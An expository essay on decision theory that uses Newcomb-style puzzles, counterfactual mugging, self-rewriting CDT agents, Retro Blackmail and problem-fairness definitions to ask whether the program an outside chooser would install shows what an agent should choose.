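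The method is more useful when the world contains a copy of the agent. In the earlier rewritten version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's line calls a fixed copy of the player's code on file, so program search favours two-boxing. A proof-searching agent would still one-box, because it can prove that the copy returns whatever `agent()` returns and so reach the same two theorems. One commenter noted that the world program need not mention the agent, because the agent can infer the dependence. Whoever writes the game therefore no longer has to decide which lines depend on the player. A causal decision theorist will reply that these theorems connect an output to the contents of box B regardless of what causes what, and that she does not accept such connections as reasons to act.

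Another difficulty doesn't depend on CDT. The argument guarantees that the theorem about the chosen output is true, but not that the other theorem describes what would have happened. A commenter showed why this matters by replacing proofs with probabilities. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2, but a badly designed source of probabilities gives 99% to both "output 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "output 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent picks output 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than output 1 would have paid. Checking the statements afterwards would reveal no error, because the one about output 2 is correct and the one about output 1 is true only because the agent didn't choose output 1.

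A more basic obstacle for people is that they don't have their source code to read. In a discussion under *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one participant suggested that an AI which knows its code S could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The participant didn't know how to apply LDT to humans, and took this as some reason to suspect that treating agents as algorithms is the wrong approach.

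### A different act as a sign of different code

The proof-searching agent can choose without considering what would really have happened if its code had returned something else. The researcher Jessica Taylor has examined what an agent should say if it does consider this. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X, although it felt free to take Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X in that situation. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, it seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y. No such world exists, because logic determines what A returns in that situation.

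One response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The robot was uncertain about its own action, reasoned about what each action implied, and acted. Taylor thinks proof-searching agents work in roughly this way. But a later robot that knows more will find the old implications vacuous, so it's hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. An agent may also become certain of its action too early. It is then trivially true that any other action leads to disaster, which gives the agent a reason to do what it was already certain it would do. Some designers prevent this with a "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves what it will do immediately does something else.

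Taylor came to prefer an alternative she calls policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some program other than A, perhaps B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. This imagined world contains no contradiction, because A still returns X and the robot in that world isn't running A. But what the robot sees at a given moment can then depend on what it would do later. The past would also be different, because the programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so.

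*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* defends imagined worlds of this kind. If we edit only the decision, we get an agent who was going to turn left until the last moment and then magically turns right. If we also edit the past, we get a world that could have happened. Nothing in that world causes anything earlier than itself, because we work backwards only while constructing it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly asks why an FDT agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the act.

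The obvious objection is that nothing determines which other program the robot would have had. Countless programs return Y in that situation, and they may differ in everything else they do. When a commenter raised this, Taylor agreed that it remains a theoretical problem, but replied that the choice of program often makes no difference and that we can sometimes assume a particular family of programs. It makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who cares only about the choice leaves box B empty for every program that two-boxes. It would matter if the predictor rewarded a particular algorithm.

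Another commenter proposed choosing the program that is like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but it is hard to explain why anyone would have written a program with that single exception.

Abram Demski raised the opposite worry, that the most likely world containing a different program may look nothing like ours. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that still goes right after all that experience. Such code might be most common in worlds where going right usually yields 100. The agent would then go right and get 5. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine an optimizer's code calculating that 5 is better than 10. She also expected her approach to have much in common with EDT, since both treat an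 agent's policy as determining what kind of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still thought it would run into the problem he had raised.

### Outputs and policies, not code

None of these proposals lets a player at the boxes literally choose its source code. Even in Taylor's, the robot only imagines having had B all along and never exchanges A for B. An engineer can literally choose code, and so can an agent that is able to rewrite itself before the predictor examines it.

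An agent with fixed code can still choose its output, and most formal statements of these theories already treat the choice as one of output. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier relative of FDT, the decision-maker is a computational process. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), FDT agents consider which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) adds that agents should count the effects across all instances of the algorithm. Even *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asked what S should be, went on to describe an S that picks an output string.

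An agent with fixed code can also choose a policy, because its code can run the search over complete mappings from observations to outputs that UDT1.1 requires. Whether the agent should choose individual outputs or whole policies depends on what it should do with its observations, and fixed code can do either.

If Casper gives up the literal version, however, he can't use his causal argument for one-boxing code to justify the agent's choice. That argument depends on someone choosing the code before the prediction, and an agent that settles only an output or a policy deliberates afterwards. To justify one-boxing, the agent needs another reason to treat the prediction as varying with its output, such as a logical implication, a shared function or the thought that its code would have been different. A causal decision theorist can reject all of these reasons and still agree with Casper about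 what code an engineer should install.

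## Deciding who chooses, when, and by which theory

A program is best only from some point of view, and a common choice is the agent's own at an earlier time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an "ex ante" perspective, based on what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some hypothetical point before it faced the decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would want to commit to one-boxing at any point before the prediction. In other games, the answer depends on which earlier point we pick and what the agent knew then.

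### Before and after the coin toss

Counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that Dai wrote out in code, is the simplest example. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. (In Nesov's original, Omega asks for the money on tails, and later forum pages use both versions.) Omega is honest and will never meet the agent again. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov notes that an agent that knew in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay.

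Suppose someone picks the agent's program before the toss. A refusing program gains and loses nothing. A paying program has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. If the chance of tails is t instead of one half, the paying program's expected gain is

t × $10,000 − (1 − t) × $100 = $10,100t − $100

This is positive when t is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. So the chooser would install the paying program even if she thought the coin had a 99% chance of landing heads, though she would gain only $1 on average.

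| What the chooser knows | Paying program | Refusing program |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair and hasn't landed | +$4,950 | $0 |
| The coin has a 99% chance of landing heads | +$1 | $0 |
| The coin has landed heads | −$100 | $0 |
| The coin has landed tails, but Omega hasn't made its prediction | +$10,000 | $0 |

The rules, the programs, and the chooser's desire for money are the same in every row. Only her information differs, and that changes which program is best. Under UDT, an agent that has seen heads should still use the first row. The contents of that row don't settle whether the agent has any reason to do so.

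The first row is harder to fill in than it looks. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation come from. Nesov specified that the coin is deterministic, so they describe the ignorance of someone who can't work out how it will land. An outside chooser with a complete description of the universe would know that the coin lands heads, and she would install the refusing program. The calculation gives $4,950 only if the chooser stands outside the universe but knows no more about the coin than an ordinary person inside it.

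The chooser also needs a view on which games the agent will meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. Let n be the chance that the agent meets No-mega, and suppose that otherwise it meets Omega. The paying program then has an expected gain of (1 − n) × $4,950, and the refusing program one of n × $10,000. Refusing is better if n is above 99/299, or about 33%. (A commenter who did this calculation got 9/29, but counted the loss on heads as $1,000 instead of $100.)

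Someone replied that one could just as easily imagine a being that rewards the opposite behaviour, so the two would cancel out. That may be right, but it is a claim about how likely each being is, and the chooser cannot rank the programs without such claims.

Another commenter presented the difficulty as a dilemma. The agent could use the beliefs it had before it knew whether it would meet Omega or No-mega, but then it would be ignoring the better ones it has now. Or it could use everything it knows now, but that includes the result of the toss, so paying just loses $100. A defender of UDT answered that an updateless agent's policy can still be to pay Omega and keep the money when anyone else asks. This is correct, but the agent still has to evaluate the policy using some starting beliefs, called a prior. If the prior makes No-mega likely enough, the best policy is to refuse even when Omega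 is standing in front of the agent.

### How ignorant the chooser should be

With an ordinary coin, we can tell the chooser to decide before the toss. But suppose Omega asks for money if some distant digit of π is odd. That digit had its value even before anyone calculated it, so a chooser who calculates quickly might know the result before she has compared the programs.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) addresses this using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent acts on the improved probabilities. In a mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, this agent learns to pay, provided the first stage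 is too short for the inductor to work out the digit.

The agent's designer has to decide how long the first stage should be, and Demski offers no principled way to do this. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit when it chooses its policy, and it refuses to pay. If it is too short, the agent chooses its policy when it understands hardly anything and may take absurd possibilities seriously. In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether adding an even earlier stage would help, with the agent deciding at each stage how to use the next. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon, but also let it make more silly decisions early on, when it is very ignorant. He thought the problem had no general solution, because picking the right stopping point requires already knowing which information to leave out.

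Even knowing that the agent exists can lead the chooser to pick a worse program. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. A chooser who doesn't know whether the agent will exist therefore picks a program that plants flowers, while one who already knows that it exists sees no reason to plant them and picks a program that doesn't.

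Demski concluded that a decision problem, written as a function of the agent, has a series of forms that depend on how much thinking the chooser has done, and that no single form is the correct one. This makes Premises 1 and 2 hard to separate, because anyone asking for the best-scoring program must first say how much the chooser knows when she writes down the function.

### A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7:00

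Two choosers with the same beliefs and theory can also pick different programs because they choose at different times. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7:00. At 9:00, the agent will play two Newcomb games, each with a 99% accurate predictor. The first predictor scanned the agent's code at 6:00, and the second will scan it at 8:00. The first predictor knows about the coming rewrite and can work out what the agent will turn itself into.

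In the first game, the predictor already has all her information when the agent rewrites its code, so the agent gives itself code that takes both boxes. In the second game, the rewrite affects what the predictor sees, so the agent gives itself code that one-boxes.

The resulting program, Son-of-CDT, one-boxes if the predictor's information comes from after 7:00 and two-boxes if it comes from before. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same pattern in an agent built by a CDT agent. The new agent one-boxes if Omega examined it directly, but two-boxes if Omega examined its maker and worked out what the maker would build.

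These are the average takings of three programs the agent might be running at 9:00:

| Program | Game with the 6:00 scan | Game with the 8:00 scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes in both | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxes in both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |

An outside chooser picking the program before 6:00 would take the first row. The agent at 7:00 would accept the other two rows but not that one. Like the CDT player at the boxes, it assumes the same 1% chance of a full box whichever option it considers. It therefore values one-boxing in the first game at only $10,000, and a program that one-boxes in both games at $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than Son-of-CDT.

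A CDT agent would write an exception for early scans, even though a plain one-boxing program is simpler and would make more money. To choose the plain program, the agent would have to reason that the first predictor foresaw the rewrite, and so will have filled the box if the agent writes that program. CDT rejects this reasoning, and an agent that accepted it would one-box without rewriting anything.

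The 7:00 boundary also applies to copies. According to Arbital, an agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone made after 7:00 but defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone rewrites itself the same way. Any agents that Son-of-CDT creates keep the original boundary, which Arbital calls "a special moment of magical significance".

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT tells agents to abandon it for future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. A causal decision theorist can reply that 7:00 is not an arbitrary cutoff, because that is when the rewrite starts to have effects. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't support Casper's claim that CDT would select FDT. If the agent itself chooses at 7:00, CDT would select FDT for the second game but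 not for the first.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a CDT agent that thinks it might be an entity in the predictor's mind rather than the real player. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being a simulation and cares only about the real player's money. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the real player, two-boxing gains $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on causal grounds if s is above 1/1,001. This argument doesn't require an earlier chooser, but the predictor must run something the agent could mistake itself for. The paper also considers whether an agent should identify with the prediction when the predictor doesn't literally simulate it, which is much harder to defend.

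### Retro Blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that an agent can be vulnerable to predictions made before it rewrote itself, even if it did so early in life, because anyone with a copy of its original code can deliberately put it in a situation that depends on such a prediction.

The paper starts with an ordinary case of blackmail. An AI agent has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher has a virus that, once deployed, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He reads the agent's code first and deploys the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. But if a CDT agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it will become an agent that refuses, and the researcher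 will not deploy the virus.

In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He knows this and uses the original code to work out what the agent will become. A refusing program would still protect the agent, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not deploy the virus. But his forecast comes from the old code, which nothing the agent does now can affect. The CDT agent therefore assigns some fixed probability b to being blackmailed and compares:

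Expected loss if it will pay: b × $100 million

Expected loss if it will refuse: b × $150 million

If b is above zero, the agent expects to lose less by paying, so it doesn't change itself. The researcher foresees this too and collects his $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain to be blackmailed would pay as much as $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse.

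According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an updateless version of CDT, which chooses a whole policy before it observes anything, still pays because it treats the researcher's forecast from the old code as independent of its policy. But whoever writes the original code determines what the researcher will read, so even if she follows CDT, she will write code that refuses to pay. A blackmailer who had studied her before she wrote the code, and had worked out what she would write, could still blackmail her in the same way.

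The best program also depends on how many blackmailers are this cautious. Suppose a fraction e of them are reckless and deploy the virus whatever they expect the agent to do. An agent that pays loses $100 million to every blackmailer it meets. An agent that refuses loses $150 million, but only to the reckless ones, so its average loss is e × $150 million. Refusing is better only if e is below two thirds. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher is never reckless, so an outside chooser who knows the setup will pick the refusing program.

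### One designer or two

A chooser who follows CDT may not choose FDT, even if she acts before anyone has predicted or copied anything. Suppose two robots play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If a single designer writes one program and both robots run it, her choice causes both moves. She is comparing 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so under CDT she should write a program that cooperates.

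Now suppose that two designers, Ana and Ben, each write one robot. They had the same training and think alike, but neither robot's code has any effect on the other robot. Ana wants the highest score for her robot. If c is the chance that Ben's robot will cooperate, her options are:

Write a cooperator: 2c

Write a defector: 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1

The defector scores 1 more whatever c is, so Ana writes a defector if she follows CDT. Ben reasons the same way, and each robot gets 1 when it could have had 2. The designers now face the dilemma themselves, so choosing the code instead of the act hasn't solved it.

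Soares and Fallenstein show the same switch in one agent over time. A CDT agent will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it can rewrite itself before being copied, then under CDT it should become a cooperator. If the copies can rewrite themselves only after the copying, then under CDT both should stay as they are and defect. Each copy is then in Ana's position, because it can design its own future self but not the other copy's.

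Designers who follow another theory may do better. Suppose Ana follows EDT and believes that Ben will make the same choice as she does with probability r. A cooperating robot then has an expected score of 2r and a defecting robot has 3 − 2r, so she writes a cooperator if r is above 75%. An FDT designer cooperates if both designers compute the same function, as two exact copies would. The right choice is less clear if the other designer only thinks in a similar way. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this kind of logical dependence.

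A CDT designer can also get cooperation if the robots can read each other's code. Arbital describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other player cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If Ben has written a robot like this, Ana's code affects what his robot does, so CDT gives her a reason to write one that provably cooperates. She has no such reason if Ben's robot always defects.

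This example also helps to define Son-of-CDT more precisely. The page *Son of CDT* describes the agent as counting only those logical correlations that are effects of its own creation. This fits better than the broader description in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, where the agent follows LDT for correlations formed after the rewrite. Ana and Ben's robots might come to resemble each other after 7:00 without either designer having caused the resemblance, and a CDT designer would have no reason to make her robot respond to it.

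Anyone who appeals to an outside chooser must therefore say how many programs the chooser sets. If she picks one program for everyone who reasons as Ana does, she is like the single designer and picks cooperation. If she picks only Ana's program and another outside chooser picks Ben's, the two choosers are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

### Which theory the chooser should use

The chooser needs a decision theory too. This is easy to overlook in Newcomb's problem, because CDT, EDT and FDT all favour one-boxing code, but she can't do without one in the case of Ana and Ben. If she uses FDT, her choice can't serve as an independent argument for FDT. If she uses CDT, we need to explain why CDT is good enough for choosing programs but not for choosing boxes. Any other theory we use to settle this would need its own justification, and so on.

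A commenter on Casper's post, *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* (2020), wrote that every dispute in decision theory is about which algorithm is normative, meaning the one an agent ought to follow. The commenter noted that supporters of CDT consider it normative even though Son-of-CDT is more useful by CDT's own standard. So someone can use CDT to choose the program without accepting that the chosen program follows the correct theory of rational choice.

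We could try to end the regress by looking for a theory whose followers would choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares say causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test. But passing it isn't enough, as Arbital shows with Alphabetical Decision Theory, under which an agent always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent following this theory would choose it over both CDT and Logical Decision Theory (LDT). Arbital's case for LDT therefore also relies on LDT agents ending up richer across a wider range of problems.

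No theory passes the test in every possible game. Arbital mentions a being called Upsilon, which puts the million in box B only for agents that one-box because of alphabetical order. An FDT chooser who expected to meet Upsilon would send in an agent that chooses by alphabetical order. Arbital excludes such games as unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision and not just on what it would do. This restriction is reasonable, but Arbital also says that each decision theory has its own class of problems that it treats as fair. Someone has to choose among these classes before "the theory that chooses itself" can identify a single theory.

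A participant in the forum debate suggested another way to stop the regress. A chooser outside the universe has no past, so she doesn't need CDT, EDT or FDT. She can choose the program with the highest expected payoff, using a naive theory that ignores the past.

This works for some games. CDT and EDT disagree only when a choice is correlated with something it doesn't cause. If nobody has predicted or copied the chooser, and no lesion has influenced her, there may be no such correlation. All the theories then rank the programs the same way for one player in Newcomb's problem with known probabilities.

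The suggestion doesn't help the two outside choosers who pick programs for Ana and Ben. Neither has a past, but they may still think alike, and ignoring the past doesn't tell either of them whether to treat the other's choice as fixed. A chooser with no past also has no experience from which to form a prior, so someone else must give her probabilities for the coin landing tails and for No-mega existing. The participant's own reason for soon giving up the suggestion was that it doesn't explain why an agent inside the universe should care what such a chooser would pick.

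Even if we drop the chooser and compare the plans' expected utilities directly, we still need a date and a theory to calculate them. Schwarz considers this kind of comparison because a hypothetical choice can change the situation. If you really could choose between plans, you might be given worse options as a result. He suggests that we might instead ask which plan maximizes expected utility, without asking whether you could rationally decide in its favour. But for a causal decision theorist, the answer depends on the date, because the plan to one-box has the higher expected utility before the prediction and the lower afterwards.

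## Checking how the payoffs depend on the program

A program may win because of what it does, because of what it would have done in some other case, or because of how its code is written. An agent with different code can copy the winner's behaviour but not its code. So before anyone concludes from "the best program does X" that an agent should do X, they have to find out which of these the program's payoff depended on.

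### Acts, policies and text

In the simplest games, nobody reacts to the agent until it has acted. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* gives the example of someone who pays an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. Every program that chooses X earns $10, whatever it would have done in other situations.

In other games, someone reacts to the agent's policy before the agent has carried it out. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a forum post that draws such games as tree diagrams, compares these parties to telepathic robots, which behave mechanically but can see into the player's mind before she acts. Newcomb's predictor is one of them. The dependence is easier to see in the glass-box version, usually called Transparent Newcomb, where the policy has two entries. Writers differ over which entry the predictor checks. She may fill box B for agents who would leave box A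 behind on seeing B full, for agents who would do so on seeing B empty, or only for agents who would do so in both cases. If she predicts perfectly, the four policies earn these amounts:

| Policy | She checks the full case | She checks the empty case | She checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B only if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
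| Both if full, B only if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best program in the middle column sees a full box, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The box is full because of what the program would have done if it had seen an empty one, which never happens. Someone who noticed only that the best program takes both boxes, and so decided always to take both, would end up in the bottom row with $1,000.

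A commenter on Casper's post invented Alpha, a being that cares about the text of the program, much as Upsilon does. Alpha reads the agent's source code, rewards only code that chooses by alphabetical order, and punishes agents that reach the same choice in another way. In Casper's own example, the Mind Police read an agent's mind and destroy the agent if it uses a particular theory, such as FDT, whatever it chooses. Otherwise they do nothing.

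To tell these games apart, we can first swap the program for another with the same policy. If the payoff changes, it depends on the program's text. If it doesn't, we can change what the program would do in a case that never comes up. If the payoff changes this time, it depends on the policy and not just on the act.

### Why every theory loses some game

Anyone can build a game that defeats a given theory by naming the theory in the rules. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by the forum writer drnickbone, includes one such game, called Discrimination. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), the earlier relative of FDT, and otherwise contains $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every setting.

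An agent could try to escape by changing its theory. Casper thought that any sensible theory would imply that its users should replace it before meeting police who were looking for it. He therefore distinguished static theories, which never overwrite themselves, from "autoupdatable" ones, which might. But the police could just as well destroy every agent with an autoupdatable theory.

One commenter pointed out that a rewrite helps only against police who read the current code. A CDT agent that has just switched to EDT still has a long record of acting like a CDT agent, and police who go by past behaviour may destroy it for that. Or they may realise that it switches theories. In that case others can realise it too, and could use false threats to frighten it into adopting a theory they know how to exploit.

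### Whether leaving these games out begs the question

Many authors set such games aside as unfair, as Arbital does with Upsilon. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a fair game's payoffs can depend on agents' choices and policies, but not directly on their algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower informal standard, under which the outcome can depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The two standards can differ on a game in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The game is unfair by the narrower standard because the payment depends on behaviour in a different dilemma, but it is fair by the wider one if an agent's policy includes what it would do in other games. No-mega, who rewards agents for refusing to pay Omega, raises the same difficulty.

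Causal decision theorists have long replied to one-boxers that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, much as Alpha does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards any agent that predictably takes one box, however the agent arrives at that choice. In their view, agents may not control which decision procedure they implement, but they do control which action they output. They add that we know from other dilemmas that choosing by alphabetical order is foolish. There is no such agreement about one-boxing, so dismissing its success as a reward for irrationality assumes what is in dispute.

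A causal decision theorist can make the same complaint about their definition. Each theory has its own class of fair games, and she could count as fair only those whose payoffs depend on acts alone, where CDT does as well as any theory. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair because, as she sees it, someone facing the boxes can't affect the prediction, just as they can't affect their own code. Counting wins in fair games therefore can't settle the dispute between the two theories.

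Leaving out Alpha is easier to defend. Alpha punishes CDT, EDT and FDT agents alike, so excluding it doesn't favour any of them. Another reason to exclude it doesn't depend on who wins. If the payoff depends only on the text of the code, an agent whose code is already fixed can't do better by choosing differently, so we can't use the game to tell which choice is right. This second reason doesn't apply to an engineer, because she writes the text.

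Even in an unfair game, an agent should choose well if its choice affects its payoff. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which CDT agents also receive a billion dollars for turning up. A TDT agent can't match that, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

### Fair games that single out one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* also describes games that pass the usual test of fairness but still put one theory at a disadvantage. In one of them, Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and nothing otherwise. A TDT player reasons that her choice must match the simulated agent's, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Forum writers later called the version with a simulated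 UDT agent the anti-Newcomb problem.

In this game, the predictor's line calls a fixed program, as it did when the player's code was on file, so Omega never examines the actual player. For a TDT player, that program happens to be her own. Once the simulation has run, the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes.

In another of drnickbone's games, the player may take one of ten boxes. Omega runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered such box if several tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work out that the money is therefore in box 1 and take it.

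A commenter proposed a version of the two-box game that treats the theories more evenly. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent, which two-boxes, or a TDT agent, which one-boxes. The average takings are:

CDT player: ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000

TDT player: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $0 = $500,000

(The commenter gave the first figure as $500,500.) The CDT program takes both boxes and does better. But if the TDT program also took both boxes, both simulations would two-box, and everyone would get $1,000. The commenter concluded that the best one agent can do is not always the best that any agent could do. Someone else replied that CDT is still making a mistake here but loses less money by it. Whatever the other theory's users do, each theory's users average $499,000 more if they all take one box than if they all take both.

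This is a serious problem for the argument from the best program. Nobody in the game inspects the player's code, and the best program takes both boxes. Yet a TDT agent would, by her own reckoning, lose $499,000 by following its example. Causal decision theorists will say that she should take both boxes anyway because the simulation is over, but they would have said so without comparing any programs.

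Some commenters denied that these games were fair, because every player except the TDT agent knows that she isn't the one in the simulation, so the TDT agent faces a different problem. Others agreed, but thought the definition fails to catch this kind of unfairness. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game, in which Omega punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of their FDT agent, Fiona. They think we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl, but they admit that they have no principled way to translate games like this in general.

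A TDT agent might also escape by being slightly different from the simulated one. One commenter imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a line stating their names. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell he isn't in the simulation and take both boxes. He and Alice could still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each sees a program that differs from its own only in the name. But Bob's escape works only if Omega reveals enough of the code, and Omega can always simulate Bob instead. A later proof in provability logic showed that no theory in one precisely defined family does best in every fair game.

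The designer and the agent can disagree even when Omega simulates whichever theory is correct. The writer who named the anti-Newcomb problem argued that an agent with the correct theory would take both boxes and get $1,000. Its builder can't change what the correct theory recommends, so if that theory recommends two-boxing, she gains nothing by building a one-boxer. A critic replied that the agent's own choice determines what the simulated agent does, so the agent could have had $1,000,000 by taking one box. It would then do worse than a CDT agent in the same game, but far better than by taking both boxes.

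### A mixture of games

Calling Alpha unfair doesn't tell a designer how often her robot will meet someone like Alpha. Suppose it meets Alpha with probability r and otherwise plays the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Alpha pays $1,000,000 to an alphabetical program and nothing to any other. In Newcomb's problem, the alphabetical program takes both boxes, because "both boxes" comes before "one box". The expected payoffs are:

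Alphabetical program: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $11,000

One-boxing program: (1 − r) × $990,000

They are equal when r × $1,000,000 = (1 − r) × $979,000, which gives r = 979/1,979, or about 0.49.

| Chance of meeting Alpha | Alphabetical program | One-boxing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 0.25 | $258,250 | $742,500 |
| 0.75 | $752,750 | $247,500 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The result also depends on details that have nothing to do with good decision-making. If the options were called "abandon box A" and "both boxes", the alphabetical program would one-box and be the better choice for any r above zero. If Alpha looked only at how the code handles Alpha's own game, a program could choose alphabetically there and one-box everywhere else, which would beat both programs in the table.

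As with No-mega, which program is best depends on which games it will face and how often. One forum participant doubted that a class of fair problems was much use, and suggested looking for the theory with the best trade-offs across the problems that we or our AIs should expect. That is the right standard for the designer. An agent whose code is already fixed can still use it to choose a policy, though not to choose its code.

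### Predictors who set traps

The mix of games matters even if nobody reads the code. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him after the rescue. He leaves a CDT agent in the desert because she would have no reason to pay once in town, but he rescues an FDT agent because she would pay.

A commenter on Casper's post worried about predictors who would exploit this. In the commenter's example, a trapper strands people on purpose, then demands 10% of their income every year for rescuing them. He ignores CDT agents because he knows they won't pay. FDT agents would also refuse if they knew it was a trap, so he has good reason to hide it. Other rescuers are honest and charge the same 10% to people stranded by accident. The commenter thought traps were probably more common than accidents, and so leaned towards becoming a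 CDT agent.

That doesn't follow without knowing the stakes. Let x be the chance that a trapper will strand an agent who would pay, y the chance that an agent will be stranded by accident and found by a rescuer, T the cost of paying and L the loss from dying. If nobody can tell a trap from an accident and all the predictions are perfect, the expected losses are:

Agent who would pay: (x + y) × T

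Agent who would refuse: y × L

Paying is better as long as x/y is below L/T − 1. If dying is 20 times as bad as paying, refusing is the better policy only if traps are more than 19 times as common as accidents.

The commenter also imagined an altruist who rescues CDT agents for free but leaves FDT agents to die if they refuse to commit to paying. The altruist treats the two agents differently because of their decision theories, even though both would refuse, so this part of the example is unfair in the same way as the Mind Police. Casper responded that the whole problem was a hard question about priors, not about the framework. The commenter agreed that the task was now to work out which of these situations to expect, and how often.

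### Demski's definition

Demski's definition of a decision problem in *Coherent Care* makes games like Alpha's impossible to express. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs, its preferences and the actions open to it. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. The decision problem, which may involve chance, takes the whole procedure as its input. It can call the procedure on any number of decision-points and use the actions returned, but it has no access to the procedure's source code.

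The Transparent Newcomb game in which the predictor checks the full case fits this definition:

```
def transparent_newcomb(procedure):
    if procedure("B is full") == "one box":    # the predictor's check
        seen, box_B = "B is full", 1000000
    else:
        seen, box_B = "B is empty", 0
    choice = procedure(seen)                   # the actual choice
    return box_B if choice == "one box" else box_B + 1000
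```

For an agent that always takes both boxes, the first call concerns something the agent will never see. The definition allows such calls, so it covers games that depend on policies. It also allows the anti-Newcomb problem, because a game that contains its own copy of TDT doesn't need to read the player's code. The restriction on reading source code therefore rules out Alpha and the Mind Police, but not every game that puts a particular theory at a disadvantage.

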